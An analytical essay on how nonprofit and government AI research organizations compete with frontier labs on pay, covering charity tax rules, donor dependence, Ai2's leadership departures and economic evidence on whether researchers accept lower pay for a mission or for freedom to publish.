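METR has raised its pay over time. When it was still called ARC Evals, it advertised an engineering lead role at about $250,000 to $400,000. By late 2025, its advertisement for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and it was paying $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

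METR's *Careers* promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", a comparison that leaves out shares. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary frontier-lab researcher makes about $1 million a year including shares, twice the top of METR's range for evaluation staff. The middle of Redwood's range is $600,000. The more cautious researcher in the earlier example valued a $1 million offer, partly in shares, at about $670,000, so she would give up about $70,000 a year by going to Redwood.

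Salaries of $600,000 are easier for a small organization to pay. 80,000 Hours lists Redwood as having one to ten employees, while Ai2 has about 200. Paying 200 people $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year, compared with about $43 million if each earned the midpoint of Ai2's range for research scientists.

Nonprofits also have an advantage with foreign candidates. The United States limits new H-1B visas for skilled workers each year and allocates them by lottery, but nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the limit. METR says it can probably sponsor an exempt visa, so it could hire a researcher who lost the lottery and can't take a job that depends on it, whatever the salary.

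### How much a charity may pay

American tax law requires a charity's salaries to be reasonable, meaning roughly what similar organizations would pay for similar work, but sets no ceiling on them. The comparison can include companies as well as other charities. If board members with no personal interest in the decision approve the pay in advance, use comparable figures and record their reasons at the time, the tax authority would need evidence of its own to challenge it.

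The penalties for excessive pay apply to people with substantial influence over the charity, such as its chief executive. If a director receives $900,000 for a job worth $700,000, she has to pay back the extra $200,000 and owes a tax of 25 percent of it, or $50,000. If she doesn't pay it back, she owes a further tax of 200 percent of the excess. Most researchers don't have that influence, although a charity that badly overpaid one could put its tax exemption at risk.

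A board could argue that comparable pay includes shares, since the rules count every kind of benefit. This would help it justify paying $1 million to a researcher whose offer from a frontier lab is $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in new shares. It would be much harder to justify matching a $600,000 grant from years ago that is now worth $30 million, because the company never decided to pay $30 million for that work.

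The charity itself also owes a 21 percent tax on any employee's pay above $1 million a year. The tax used to apply only to its few best-paid employees, but a 2025 law extended it to nearly all staff from 2026. A nonprofit paying Sutskever's $1.9 million would now owe another $189,000. None of the pay ranges in the table reaches $1 million, so for most nonprofit labs the limit on pay is what donors will give.

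### What happened at Ai2

Ai2 shows how much depends on those donors. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and it is best known for OLMo, a family of language models whose code and data anyone can use. On March 12, 2026, it announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, were leaving. Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring both of them, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led work on models that handle images as well as text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

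Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf doubted that trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, was also replacing its general annual grant with funding based on proposals. People with knowledge of the change expected it to favor practical uses of AI over building open models.

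Neither of these reasons is about pay, but pay may also have mattered. Microsoft's terms are private, and a board chair has little incentive to say publicly that his chief executive left for money. But people who build models would have had reason to leave even if Microsoft had only matched their salaries, because Ai2's main funder was losing interest in their work.

The change in funding also affects what Ai2 can promise new recruits. On a general grant, it can hire a scientist and let her work change as the field does, but on a project grant it can be sure of her salary only until the project ends. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. The cash would cover about 23 years of a research scientist's salary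 at the middle of Ai2's range, but only for climate work. Ai2 still has money for language models, including its part in a five-year, $152 million project, supported by Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, to build open models for science.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on training OLMo, also left Ai2 later in 2026 to continue working on open models elsewhere. In *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert (2026) describes people who once wanted to be professors and now feel they must chase money in industry. He says he struggles with this himself and came very close to taking an industry job.

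### Donations from lab employees

Nonprofits may be able to pay more in the next few years because employees of frontier labs have become rich from their shares, and some want to fund AI safety research. American tax law encourages them to give shares rather than cash. Someone who sold $1 million of shares that had cost her almost nothing might keep about $760,000 after federal tax on the gain. If she gave the shares to a charity instead, it could sell them and keep the full $1 million, and she could usually deduct the gift from her taxable income. Anthropic's matching program adds to its employees' gifts.

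Donations from Anthropic's employees could be large compared with the field's current funding. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, made $40 million of technical safety grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, according to its *Senior Program Associate* advertisement. Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of equity when the company listed. If they gave 1 percent of it to technical safety research, that would be $2.3 billion, or nearly 18 times Open Philanthropy's expected total for 2025. They can sell only in stages and may prefer other causes, so the money would arrive slowly and could be much less.

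Some of this donated money would go into higher salaries for people already in the field. There are few experienced safety researchers, so two nonprofits that each receive $10 million and want the same five people will bid against each other. Higher pay also attracts newcomers and keeps people from leaving for companies. But universities and nonprofits without such donors then have to pay more too.

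The donations also make nonprofits depend on the companies they study. Suppose METR received a large part of its budget from Anthropic employees. A report that lowered Anthropic's share price would make METR's donors poorer, and they might give less the next year. Even if METR ignored this, readers of a favorable report would have reason to wonder whether the donations had influenced it. Keeping the donated shares would make the problem worse, because METR itself would then gain when Anthropic did well. Selling them on receipt removes that financial stake and protects salaries from a fall in the price. A nonprofit with a $12 million annual payroll and $36 million in shares can pay its staff for three years if it sells at once, but for only 18 months if it waits and the price halves.

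A nonprofit lab is safer with several unrelated donors than with one, wherever the money comes from. Open Philanthropy gives general support to both Redwood Research and FAR.AI, so a change in its priorities could affect pay at both simultaneously. Ai2 had a single main funder and no backing from a frontier lab, and it still lost its leading model builders when that funder's priorities changed.

### Becoming a company

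A nonprofit that can't raise enough cash can create a company and pay researchers in that company's shares, as OpenAI did. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns it had introduced in 2019 with ordinary shares, again citing the need to attract and keep talent as one reason. The nonprofit, which had been entitled to everything above the caps, now holds about 26 percent of the shares and still controls the company. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, most of the gain will go to investors and staff, whereas under the 2019 structure most of it would have gone to the nonprofit.

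Shares can also influence people's decisions before they own any. In 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. That September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to the other two that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They said they had not challenged Musk over control because they thought their equity was good enough. The talks collapsed the same day, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half.

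Ai2 has used a narrower method, in which a few people leave to start a company around an idea while the institute stays a charity. Farhadi co-founded one of these companies, Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. A 1 percent stake would have been worth about $2 million, more than nine years' salary at the midpoint of Ai2's current range for research scientists. This method gives researchers a chance to profit without changing the institute's purpose, but only if their work can become a product, and the institute loses them at least for a time. Farhadi led machine-learning work at Apple before returning to run Ai2 in 2023.

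A lab that starts as a company, as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence did, avoids having to convert from a nonprofit later. But it gives up tax-deductible donations and the exemption from the H-1B visa lottery, and it has to satisfy investors. The most likely customers for an organization that assesses frontier labs are those labs, so it would depend on the companies it judges rather than on donors.

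### A vacant post outside the labs

One argument for turning down a frontier lab is that a senior researcher can do more good by filling a vacant leadership post elsewhere than by becoming one more senior person at the lab. If she declines the lab's offer, it may hire someone 90 percent as good, so accepting would add only a tenth of a senior researcher's work. If a nonprofit with 30 researchers has no permanent head, and its staff would get 10 percent more done under her, leading it would add as much work as three more researchers would.

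That advantage depends on the post otherwise staying empty. If the nonprofit would soon have found another leader who raised its output by 9.5 percent, she adds only 0.15 of a researcher, about the same as at the lab. Recent searches suggest that good candidates are scarce. Hilf wanted Ai2's next chief executive to have scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and he acknowledged that few people have all three. Peter Clark stepped in as interim head, as he had in 2022. CAISI also had no permanent director in July.

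Lambert thinks many people could do more good outside the labs than inside, and his own career partly supports this. He describes himself as "just about a nobody" when he joined Ai2 in October 2023. Better-known scientists were moving to companies that publish little, which left what he calls a "power vacuum", and he and a few others rose quickly to fill it. But his rise also shows that less-known researchers can fill these gaps. If a famous researcher had stayed, Lambert might have had less room to rise, so Ai2 would have gained less from keeping her than it seems.

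The main argument for staying at a frontier lab is that these labs decide how to train the most capable models and when to release them. A senior researcher who persuades her lab to delay one dangerous release may achieve more than a nonprofit director whose reports nobody has to act on. Some posts elsewhere are also vacant because they are bad jobs. A new head of Ai2 can't force its main funder to pay for frontier models, and a new head of CAISI can't stop the White House from dismissing her. The case for leaving is therefore most convincing for posts that come with secure money and some authority. FAR.AI's research lead, for example, can direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. Senior people can also create such posts by founding nonprofits, as Yoshua Bengio did with LawZero in 2025 and Jacob Steinhardt did as a co-founder of Transluce in 2024.

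A nonprofit that accepts the argument can afford to act on it because it needs only one director. Paying her $1.5 million instead of $500,000 would cost an organization of Ai2's size an extra $1.105 million a year, including the tax on high pay, or about $5,500 per employee. Its board would have to show that comparable employers pay that much, and the salaries at frontier labs make that easier to show. The same raise for all 30 researchers in the example above would cost more than $33 million a year.

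## Will researchers take less pay for a mission?

Most nonprofits and government institutes can't match a frontier lab's pay, so they hope researchers will accept less because they care about the work. Some researchers do, such as Wojciech Zaremba, who gave up about $850,000 a year to help start OpenAI as a nonprofit. Yet two years later OpenAI was losing people over pay, which suggests that a mission attracts a founding team more easily than the hundreds of people a lab may need later.

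### A model of motivated workers

Economists often analyze the trade between pay and mission with the model in Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They define a mission as the features of a project that make some people value its success beyond the money they earn from it. These may include what the organization does, how it does it and who runs it.

The employer in the model can't see how hard a worker tries, so it pays her a bonus if her project succeeds. Her effort is b + θ, where b is the bonus and θ is the value she puts on success for its own sake. If she has good offers elsewhere, the employer must make b + θ as large as the bonus she could get from a company whose work means nothing to her. If that company would pay her a $600,000 bonus and she values the success of a charity's project at $200,000, the charity can hire her with a bonus of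 $400,000, and she will work just as hard.

Under the theory of compensating differentials, a researcher offered an ordinary salary accepts the lower wage if she values the mission at more than the pay gap.

But companies can have missions too. Besley and Ghatak give the example of the Body Shop, a cosmetics retailer that opposed animal testing. Frontier labs have safety teams, and Anthropic puts a lot of effort into its mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). A nonprofit competing with such a lab can therefore expect researchers to accept less pay for its mission only to the extent that they prefer it to the lab's.

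Suppose a nonprofit pays $400,000 a year less than Anthropic, and a researcher values the nonprofit's mission at $500,000 a year. If she placed no value on Anthropic's mission, she would take the nonprofit's job. But if she values Anthropic's mission at $300,000, she prefers the nonprofit's by only $200,000, which is less than the pay gap, so she goes to Anthropic. A colleague who values the nonprofit's mission as much as she does, but thinks frontier labs make the world more dangerous, might value working at one at minus $200,000. For him the difference is $700,000, well above the pay gap, so the nonprofit can hire him. Nonprofits should therefore find it easiest to recruit people who object to what frontier labs do, and hardest to recruit those who think safety work matters most inside the labs.

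A frontier lab can also change its mission to suit the people it wants to hire. In a simple version of the model, an employer who disagrees with a worker about the mission does best by setting it halfway between their views, because the worker then puts in more effort for less pay. A company that funds alignment research partly to attract people who worry about AI is doing something similar.

The compromise works only if the worker believes it will last. Besley and Ghatak suggest that an employer might choose nonprofit status, or appoint trustees to protect the mission, because workers would otherwise fear that it would change after they joined. This should help nonprofits, although OpenAI's history shows that nonprofit status does not guarantee a stable mission. In their model, staff also become less motivated when a donor makes the organization change its mission. Something similar may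 have happened at Ai2 when its main funder lost interest in building open models.

Higher pay at companies forces employers with missions to pay more too. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why American nonprofit hospitals tied managers' pay more closely to financial results as their market became more competitive. METR's advertised salaries may have risen for a similar reason.

A researcher who cares about a mission could also stay at a frontier lab and donate to it. Besley and Ghatak think donating is usually a poor substitute for working on a cause, because donors can't fully control how an organization uses their money and many people want to take part themselves. The AI pay gap makes donating a better substitute than it is in most fields. Ignoring taxes and the delay in selling shares, a researcher who would be content with a nonprofit's $400,000 could earn $1 million at a frontier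 lab and give away $600,000 a year. That would cover someone else's salary in the nonprofit job and leave $200,000 for other work. Taking the job herself would do more good only if she were much better than the person her money could hire, or if her work at the frontier lab did harm.

In the model, all workers are equally able, so it can't show whether low pay attracts committed people or just people without a better offer. Three field experiments help answer that question, though none involved AI researchers.

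### Does low pay select for commitment?

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested whether workers ask for less pay from an employer that gives to charity. Burbano posed as a company and hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. While they waited to hear about a one-minute image task, most read about the company's charitable giving and the rest did not. Burbano then asked which payments, up to 30 cents, they would accept for the task. A random draw set the payment, and anyone who had asked for more than that lost the task, so workers had a reason to answer honestly.

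The 342 workers who read about the employer's giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11 percent less than the 15.8 cents requested by the other 92, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than workers with lower ratings, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. In a second experiment, on a site for larger freelance jobs, workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44 percent less.

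Even with discounts of this size, most nonprofits couldn't pay enough. A researcher who wants $1 million from an ordinary company would want about $890,000 after an 11 percent discount, or $560,000 after a 44 percent one. Redwood advertises salaries that high, and METR does for security engineers, but Ai2 and FAR.AI don't.

Frontier labs might get the same discount. The employer in the Mechanical Turk experiment was a for-profit company that gave some money away, so it was more like Anthropic, which matches donations, than like a charity. Burbano's survey suggests that workers took the giving as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. If so, a message about giving would appeal even to people with no interest in charity.

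A Mexican government program provides more direct evidence on low pay. In 2011 it was hiring 350 people to work with communities in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) compares 65 places randomly assigned a salary offer of 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, with 41 assigned an offer of 3,750. Applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

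Applicants at the lower wage cared slightly less about public service than those at the higher wage, the opposite of what we would expect if low pay selected for commitment. Applicants at the higher wage also scored half a point more on a 12-question intelligence test and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job. The number of applicants who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos roughly doubled at the higher wage, from about three per place to six.

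J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from a poverty research center, reports a small difference in motivation, 0.09 standard deviations, between applicants at the higher and lower wages. The effect on hiring was larger, with about 58 percent of people taking the job when offered the higher wage, compared with 43 percent at the lower wage. By paying less, the government therefore lost able applicants without attracting more committed ones.

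Dal Bó and colleagues explain that this result depends on whether able people also tend to care more about public service. If ability and public-service motivation are unrelated in the population, higher pay should attract less motivated applicants on average. AI researchers could differ from Mexican job seekers in this respect.

The Mexican job also required little financial sacrifice. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, between the two wages on offer, and only 14 percent were working when they applied. A frontier-lab researcher who joins a nonprofit may have to give up half her pay. J-PAL notes that the study did not examine whether the better-qualified applicants did better work once hired.

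Higher pay also made up for unpleasant conditions. At the lower wage, each extra 10 kilometers to work reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, but distance had almost no effect at the higher wage. An institute whose staff work under strain, as AISI's do before model releases, may therefore lose more recruits because of low pay than one with comfortable jobs.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, followed recruits on the job. In 2010 Zambia was hiring for a new government post, the community health assistant. Recruitment posters in 24 randomly chosen districts stressed the chance of a career in jobs such as nursing, while those in another 24 stressed service to the community. All recruits then trained together for a year and got the same information about careers, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

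The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. On average these applicants cared a little less about their communities, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and it did not appear among the most able applicants, whom local panels tended to hire. Workers recruited with career posters made 29 percent more household visits than the other workers and stayed in the job at a similar rate. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower.

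Ashraf and colleagues argue that the most able applicants cared so much because people with good alternatives have little reason to apply for a modestly paid public job unless the work matters to them. Someone with few alternatives may apply because it is the best job available. Accepting $400,000 from a nonprofit is therefore strong evidence of commitment if a researcher has a $1 million offer, but very weak evidence if she has no other offer.

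The posters in the Zambian experiment varied career prospects and didn't mention pay. A nonprofit could try the same approach cheaply by telling candidates what its former staff went on to do. Higher pay may work differently. Ashraf and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deserranno in which expecting higher earnings discouraged community-minded people from applying to a charity. The job combined health work with selling, so high earnings may have made it look more commercial. A nonprofit lab with very high salaries could give the same impression.

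Pay can select for commitment without driving away able people, but only within a range. Suppose a nonprofit has 100 potential recruits. Twenty are very able and have offers of $1 million a year elsewhere, and the other 80 have offers of $400,000. Half of each group value the nonprofit's mission at $500,000 a year more than the other employer's, and half at $100,000 more. The table shows who would accept the nonprofit's offer at three salaries.

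| Nonprofit's pay | 10 able, more committed | 10 able, less committed | The other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | No | No | Yes |
| $550,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $950,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At $350,000, the nonprofit loses all the able people and doesn't screen the others for commitment, since even the less committed among them will give up $50,000. At $550,000, it can fill ten posts with people who are both able and committed, if it can recognize ability. At $950,000, it gets all 20 able people but needs another way to tell which of them are committed.

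### Amodei's warning about recruits

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned staff that more and more people are joining the company for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The original source is an Axios story of August 3, 2026 about competition for AI researchers, which IT之家's *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026) summarized the next day. Landymore's *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (2026) reports the same concern about new hires, but the insult in its headline is not a quotation from Amodei.

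His impression is plausible, because in Ashraf and colleagues' model better rewards attract more people who care less about the work. But it is only an impression, and Anthropic's growth could also explain it. A company with thousands of employees has to hire beyond the people who share its founders' views. Amodei also has a reason to stress the mission, since staff who care about it are less likely to leave for a higher offer.

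Later in August, Axios reported that Anthropic was asking job candidates a blunt question about money in interviews. Candidates can rehearse their answers to such questions. 新智元 repeats an internet user's story about an applicant who deleted old posts supporting open-source software, practiced describing it as a security risk, and got a job at $1 million a year. The story may not be true, but that much money gives applicants a strong reason to rehearse. Taking a large pay cut is harder to fake than an interview answer, which gives nonprofits some advantage in identifying committed people.

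Amodei also wants new hires to put pressure on the rival companies they rejected by explaining their choice to them. He expects a rival to tire of hearing such explanations after about five of them, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. If rivals respond by taking safety more seriously, researchers who care about it will have more employers to choose from. That may be good for safety, but it would reduce the advantage that a nonprofit's mission gives it in hiring.

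Anthropic has refused to bid for people as Meta did in 2025, and 新智元 reports that the company won't raise pay to stop rivals from hiring its staff. Amodei would let someone leave for a higher offer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He argues that matching outside offers would be unfair to colleagues and would damage the company's culture. It could also be very expensive. If Anthropic gave one researcher an extra $10 million and then gave the same to 50 colleagues of similar ability, the total would be $510 million.

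Anthropic's staff are still well paid under this policy. 新智元 puts typical annual pay at about $375,000 for a junior software engineer, a third of it in options, and $562,000 for a senior one. The equity can also rise in value. A nonprofit that refused to match outside offers would take a bigger risk, because its staff have no unvested shares to keep them from leaving.

### Why refusals and moves are hard to interpret

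Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, refused an offer from Meta, then joined Meta a few months later. His refusal is not strong evidence that researchers care about more than money, because he presumably had a large stake in his own company and may have expected to do well financially by staying. He preferred his company at the time, but the reason could have been its mission, its shares, or the freedom of running it.

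A researcher who turns down a large offer to stay at a lab that grants equity may not be accepting less pay, because she may expect her shares to rise. Suppose an Anthropic researcher has $5 million of unvested shares, and Meta offers her the same salary plus $20 million in shares and bonuses. She seems to give up $15 million by refusing, but if she expects Anthropic's shares to rise fivefold and Meta's to stay level, she expects to be $5 million better off by staying. A METR researcher who refused the same offer would give up the full $20 million, because METR has no shares. Only the METR researcher's refusal would be good evidence that she puts a very high value on the mission or some other feature of the job.

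Moves between frontier labs are weak evidence of how much pay researchers would give up for a mission, because OpenAI, Google and Thinking Machines can all grant equity. According to 新智元, Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on July 27, 2026 that she was leaving, citing exhaustion. Two days later, reports said that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on self-improving AI. Google lost John Jumper and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, around the same time. These departures do show that neither shares nor interesting work guarantees that people stay.

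Some people gave up rank to join Anthropic. 新智元 cites a count, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of eight former chief technology officers of start-ups worth at least $1 billion who had joined the company. Seven became ordinary members of its technical staff, which suggests that they wanted to do the work. They didn't necessarily give up money, because anyone who joined before 2026 received equity that later rose greatly in value.

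Moves from frontier labs to nonprofits are better evidence that researchers will take less pay for a mission, except when the researcher's shares have already made her rich. Her move is then little evidence of whether a colleague with student debt and no shares would do the same. Giving up $5 million of unvested shares as well would be better evidence of her commitment, although $5 million matters less to someone who already has $10 million.

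AISI's success in recruiting technical staff shows that many capable people will work on AI safety for a government salary. It's unclear how much pay they gave up, because AISI hasn't said how many had offers from frontier labs.

A nonprofit could collect better evidence by asking every candidate about competing offers, valuing any shares consistently, and recording who accepts. Suppose 12 of 20 candidates accept when the pay gap is under $200,000, but only 2 of 20 when it is over $500,000. The nonprofit would then know roughly how much pay candidates will give up for its mission. It should also ask willing candidates about their savings, so that it doesn't mistake wealth for commitment. Its records would still miss people who never applied because they assumed the pay was too low.

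## Will researchers take less pay to choose and publish their own work?

Competing job offers can also show how much pay researchers give up for scientific freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked biologists seeking permanent research jobs about every offer they had, including the salary and whether they could publish. Offers that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less than offers that didn't.

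### What biologists gave up

Comparing different scientists' salaries can hide this trade. Suppose a sought-after biologist can earn $90,000 at a firm that keeps her work secret, or $68,000 at one that lets her publish. A less sought-after colleague can earn $60,000 at the first firm or $45,000 at the second. If she takes the job that allows publishing and he takes the one that doesn't, an economist who sees only those two salaries will find that the publishing job pays $8,000 more. But she gave up $22,000 to publish, and he would have had to give up $15,000. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person, which removes differences in ability.

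Stern surveyed 107 biologists in 1998 and 1999. After he dropped jobs outside research and people with only one offer, 66 biologists remained, with 166 offers averaging a little over $60,000. Permission to publish made almost no difference to pay when he compared offers across different people, but it lowered the salary by about 24 percent when he compared offers to the same person. At that discount, a job that paid $60,000 without permission to publish would pay about $46,000 with it. The discount remained after he accounted for bonuses, promotion prospects and the type of employer.

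The sample is small for such an influential estimate. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that didn't, and on the few biologists who had offers of both kinds. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. A later version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, published in *Management Science* in 2004, again found that biologists accept lower pay to do science, even among non-university offers.

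The evidence on choosing one's own topics is weaker. Offers that let biologists continue their earlier research paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stern controlled for the type of employer. Research Professional News describes a later experiment in which academics chose between hypothetical professorships. They would give up substantial amounts of money for good research conditions, and early-career academics particularly valued the freedom to set their own agenda. But they were choosing between universities, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to an offer from a company.

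### How much the price varies

Perhaps few scientists are close to Stern's average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some wouldn't give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

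In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of this research, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their rules on publishing. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. These surveys don't truly replicate Stern's study, because nobody in them stood to lose a real job, but they cover far more people and support his finding that many scientists value publishing. There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers.

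Suppose AI researchers would accept an average pay cut of 25 percent to be able to publish, but a third of them would accept no cut at all. The other two-thirds would then accept an average cut of 37.5 percent, or $150,000 on a $400,000 offer. A nonprofit with only a few vacancies should look for these people.

Many of the researchers who care about publishing will be expensive for the nonprofit. Scientists who thought themselves highly able, and those from top institutions, placed a higher dollar value on publishing. They also asked for higher salaries than other candidates even when the employer allowed publishing. A frontier lab can recruit people who don't care about publishing without paying extra for secrecy. It may have to pay extra to get the best researchers, but its computing budget makes that worthwhile.

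A researcher's reason for wanting to publish also matters. If she mainly wants papers that will get her a better job, she may take a low salary for a few years and then leave for a frontier lab. A nonprofit would do better with someone who wants other scientists to use her results.

### A quarter off an AI salary

If a researcher would take 25 percent less pay to be able to publish, she would accept $300,000 from an employer that allowed it over $400,000 from a frontier lab that forbade it. METR and Redwood Research both advertise jobs that pay more than $300,000.

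For most people, freedom to publish can't replace a large grant of shares. Suppose the lab adds $1 million a year in shares to her $400,000 salary, and a nonprofit offers $400,000 in cash. If the 25% discount applies only to her salary, it is still $100,000, or a tenth of the gap between the offers. If it applies to the whole $1.4 million, it is $350,000, and she would still want $1.05 million from the nonprofit.

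It isn't clear whether AI researchers would give up a fixed sum or a fixed percentage of their pay. Stern's biologists gave up about $15,000 a year, perhaps $30,000 in today's money, and AI researchers might give up a similar sum however much they earn. But if every doubling of income is worth the same, as assumed earlier, the discount is the same percentage at every level of pay.

Publishing could matter more when a researcher also worries about risk. The more cautious researcher valued a $1 million offer at $670,000. Subtracting Stern's discount of a quarter leaves about $500,000, close to the top of METR's range for evaluation staff. However, that discount comes from comparing jobs that allow publishing with jobs that forbid it. Frontier labs allow some publishing, so their staff give up less than people whose employers forbid it.

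An estimate from biologists may not apply to AI for other reasons too. Stern recorded whether an offer included stock options but not what they were worth, and options are a much larger part of pay at frontier labs. Most of his biologists came from postdoctoral jobs and needed papers to build a reputation, while an AI researcher can also build one by writing open-source software or working at a famous lab. A biologist could probably do similar experiments whichever offer they took, but an AI researcher who leaves a frontier lab may lose access to its models.

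### Why universities can get research cheaply

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) uses Stern's result to help explain why research often starts in universities and moves to companies later. In the paper's model, a product requires a series of discoveries and earns nothing until the last one succeeds. Scientists like to choose their own approach and want extra pay if someone else chooses it. A university lets them choose, so it can pay less, but they may pursue something useless. A company pays more and directs them to the approach most likely to complete the next step.

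Suppose a researcher would accept $300,000 a year if she could always choose her approach, and would want another $800,000 to follow one she disliked. Half the time, the approach she prefers is also the useful one. A company that always directs her to the useful approach would have to pay $700,000, because she has a 50 percent chance of disliking it. A university that lets her choose would pay $300,000 but get the useful approach only half the time.

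If the useful approach has a 10 percent chance of success, and success would be worth $7 million, the company can expect to gain $700,000, which is what it pays her. The university can expect to gain $350,000, which is $50,000 more than it pays her. If success would be worth $20 million, the company can expect to gain $1.3 million more than it pays her, and the university $700,000 more. The company does better than the university once success is worth more than $8 million.

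Freedom is therefore most useful at an early stage. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. If the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, completing the first stage is worth only about $10 million, so salaries matter a lot. By the last stage, salaries are small compared with the drug's expected value. Scientists who choose their own work may also open lines of research that a company would ignore as too far from making money.

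Companies can offer some freedom too. Google and 3M apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. But managers have more reason to interfere as a project gets closer to making a profit, so scientists can't rely on promises of freedom. University administrators don't share in profits, so they have less reason to interfere. This is an argument for making a study-only lab a nonprofit.

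The model probably underestimates what a university would have to pay AI researchers, even if it gave them freedom. In the model, a scientist's alternative is a job outside research, such as driving a taxi, so a university needs to pay only what that job would. But an AI researcher's alternative is often a frontier lab. If competition between labs raised the pay of the researcher in the example to $1.5 million, she would give up $400,000 of it to choose her own approach, so the university would have to pay her $1.1 million.

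### What secrecy would cost a study-only lab

A study-only lab may have to limit researchers' freedom both to publish and to choose their work. Some results could be too dangerous to publish, such as a way to make a model produce instructions for a weapon. The lab would also have a particular purpose, so its researchers couldn't work on whatever they liked. If it pays less than its rivals because it offers freedom, each restriction makes the lower pay harder to accept.

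Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year for the right to publish everything, but the lab expects to withhold a fifth of her papers. If the lab chose those papers at random, the right to publish the rest would be worth about $80,000 to her. But the lab would withhold the most dangerous results, which may also be the most impressive. If that fifth accounted for half of what she hoped to gain by publishing, the right to publish the rest would be worth only $50,000, and the lab would have to pay her $50,000 more than if she could publish everything. She would want even more if she suspected that managers would use safety as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results.

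A fixed research agenda costs a lab less if it hires people who would have chosen that agenda anyway. The researcher in the university example wanted an extra $400,000 to give up control because she expected to dislike the company's choice half the time. If she expected to dislike it only one time in ten, she would want $80,000. An interpretability lab can therefore fix its subject without paying much more if it recruits people who already want to study interpretability and lets them choose their methods. But a lab that assigned every project and kept every result secret would restrict its researchers as much as a frontier lab does, without offering them shares.

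### Publication limits at frontier labs

Frontier labs have made it easier for other employers to compete on freedom by restricting their own researchers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now.

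*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new rules made it especially hard to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. It has also taken more control of what people work on. In the year before July 2026, it reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's authors, and staff moved to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and to other scientific projects. Aghion and colleagues would predict roughly this, since DeepMind's research had become more closely tied to a product.

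Some DeepMind staff also object to contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in October 2026 because, the company said, they had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

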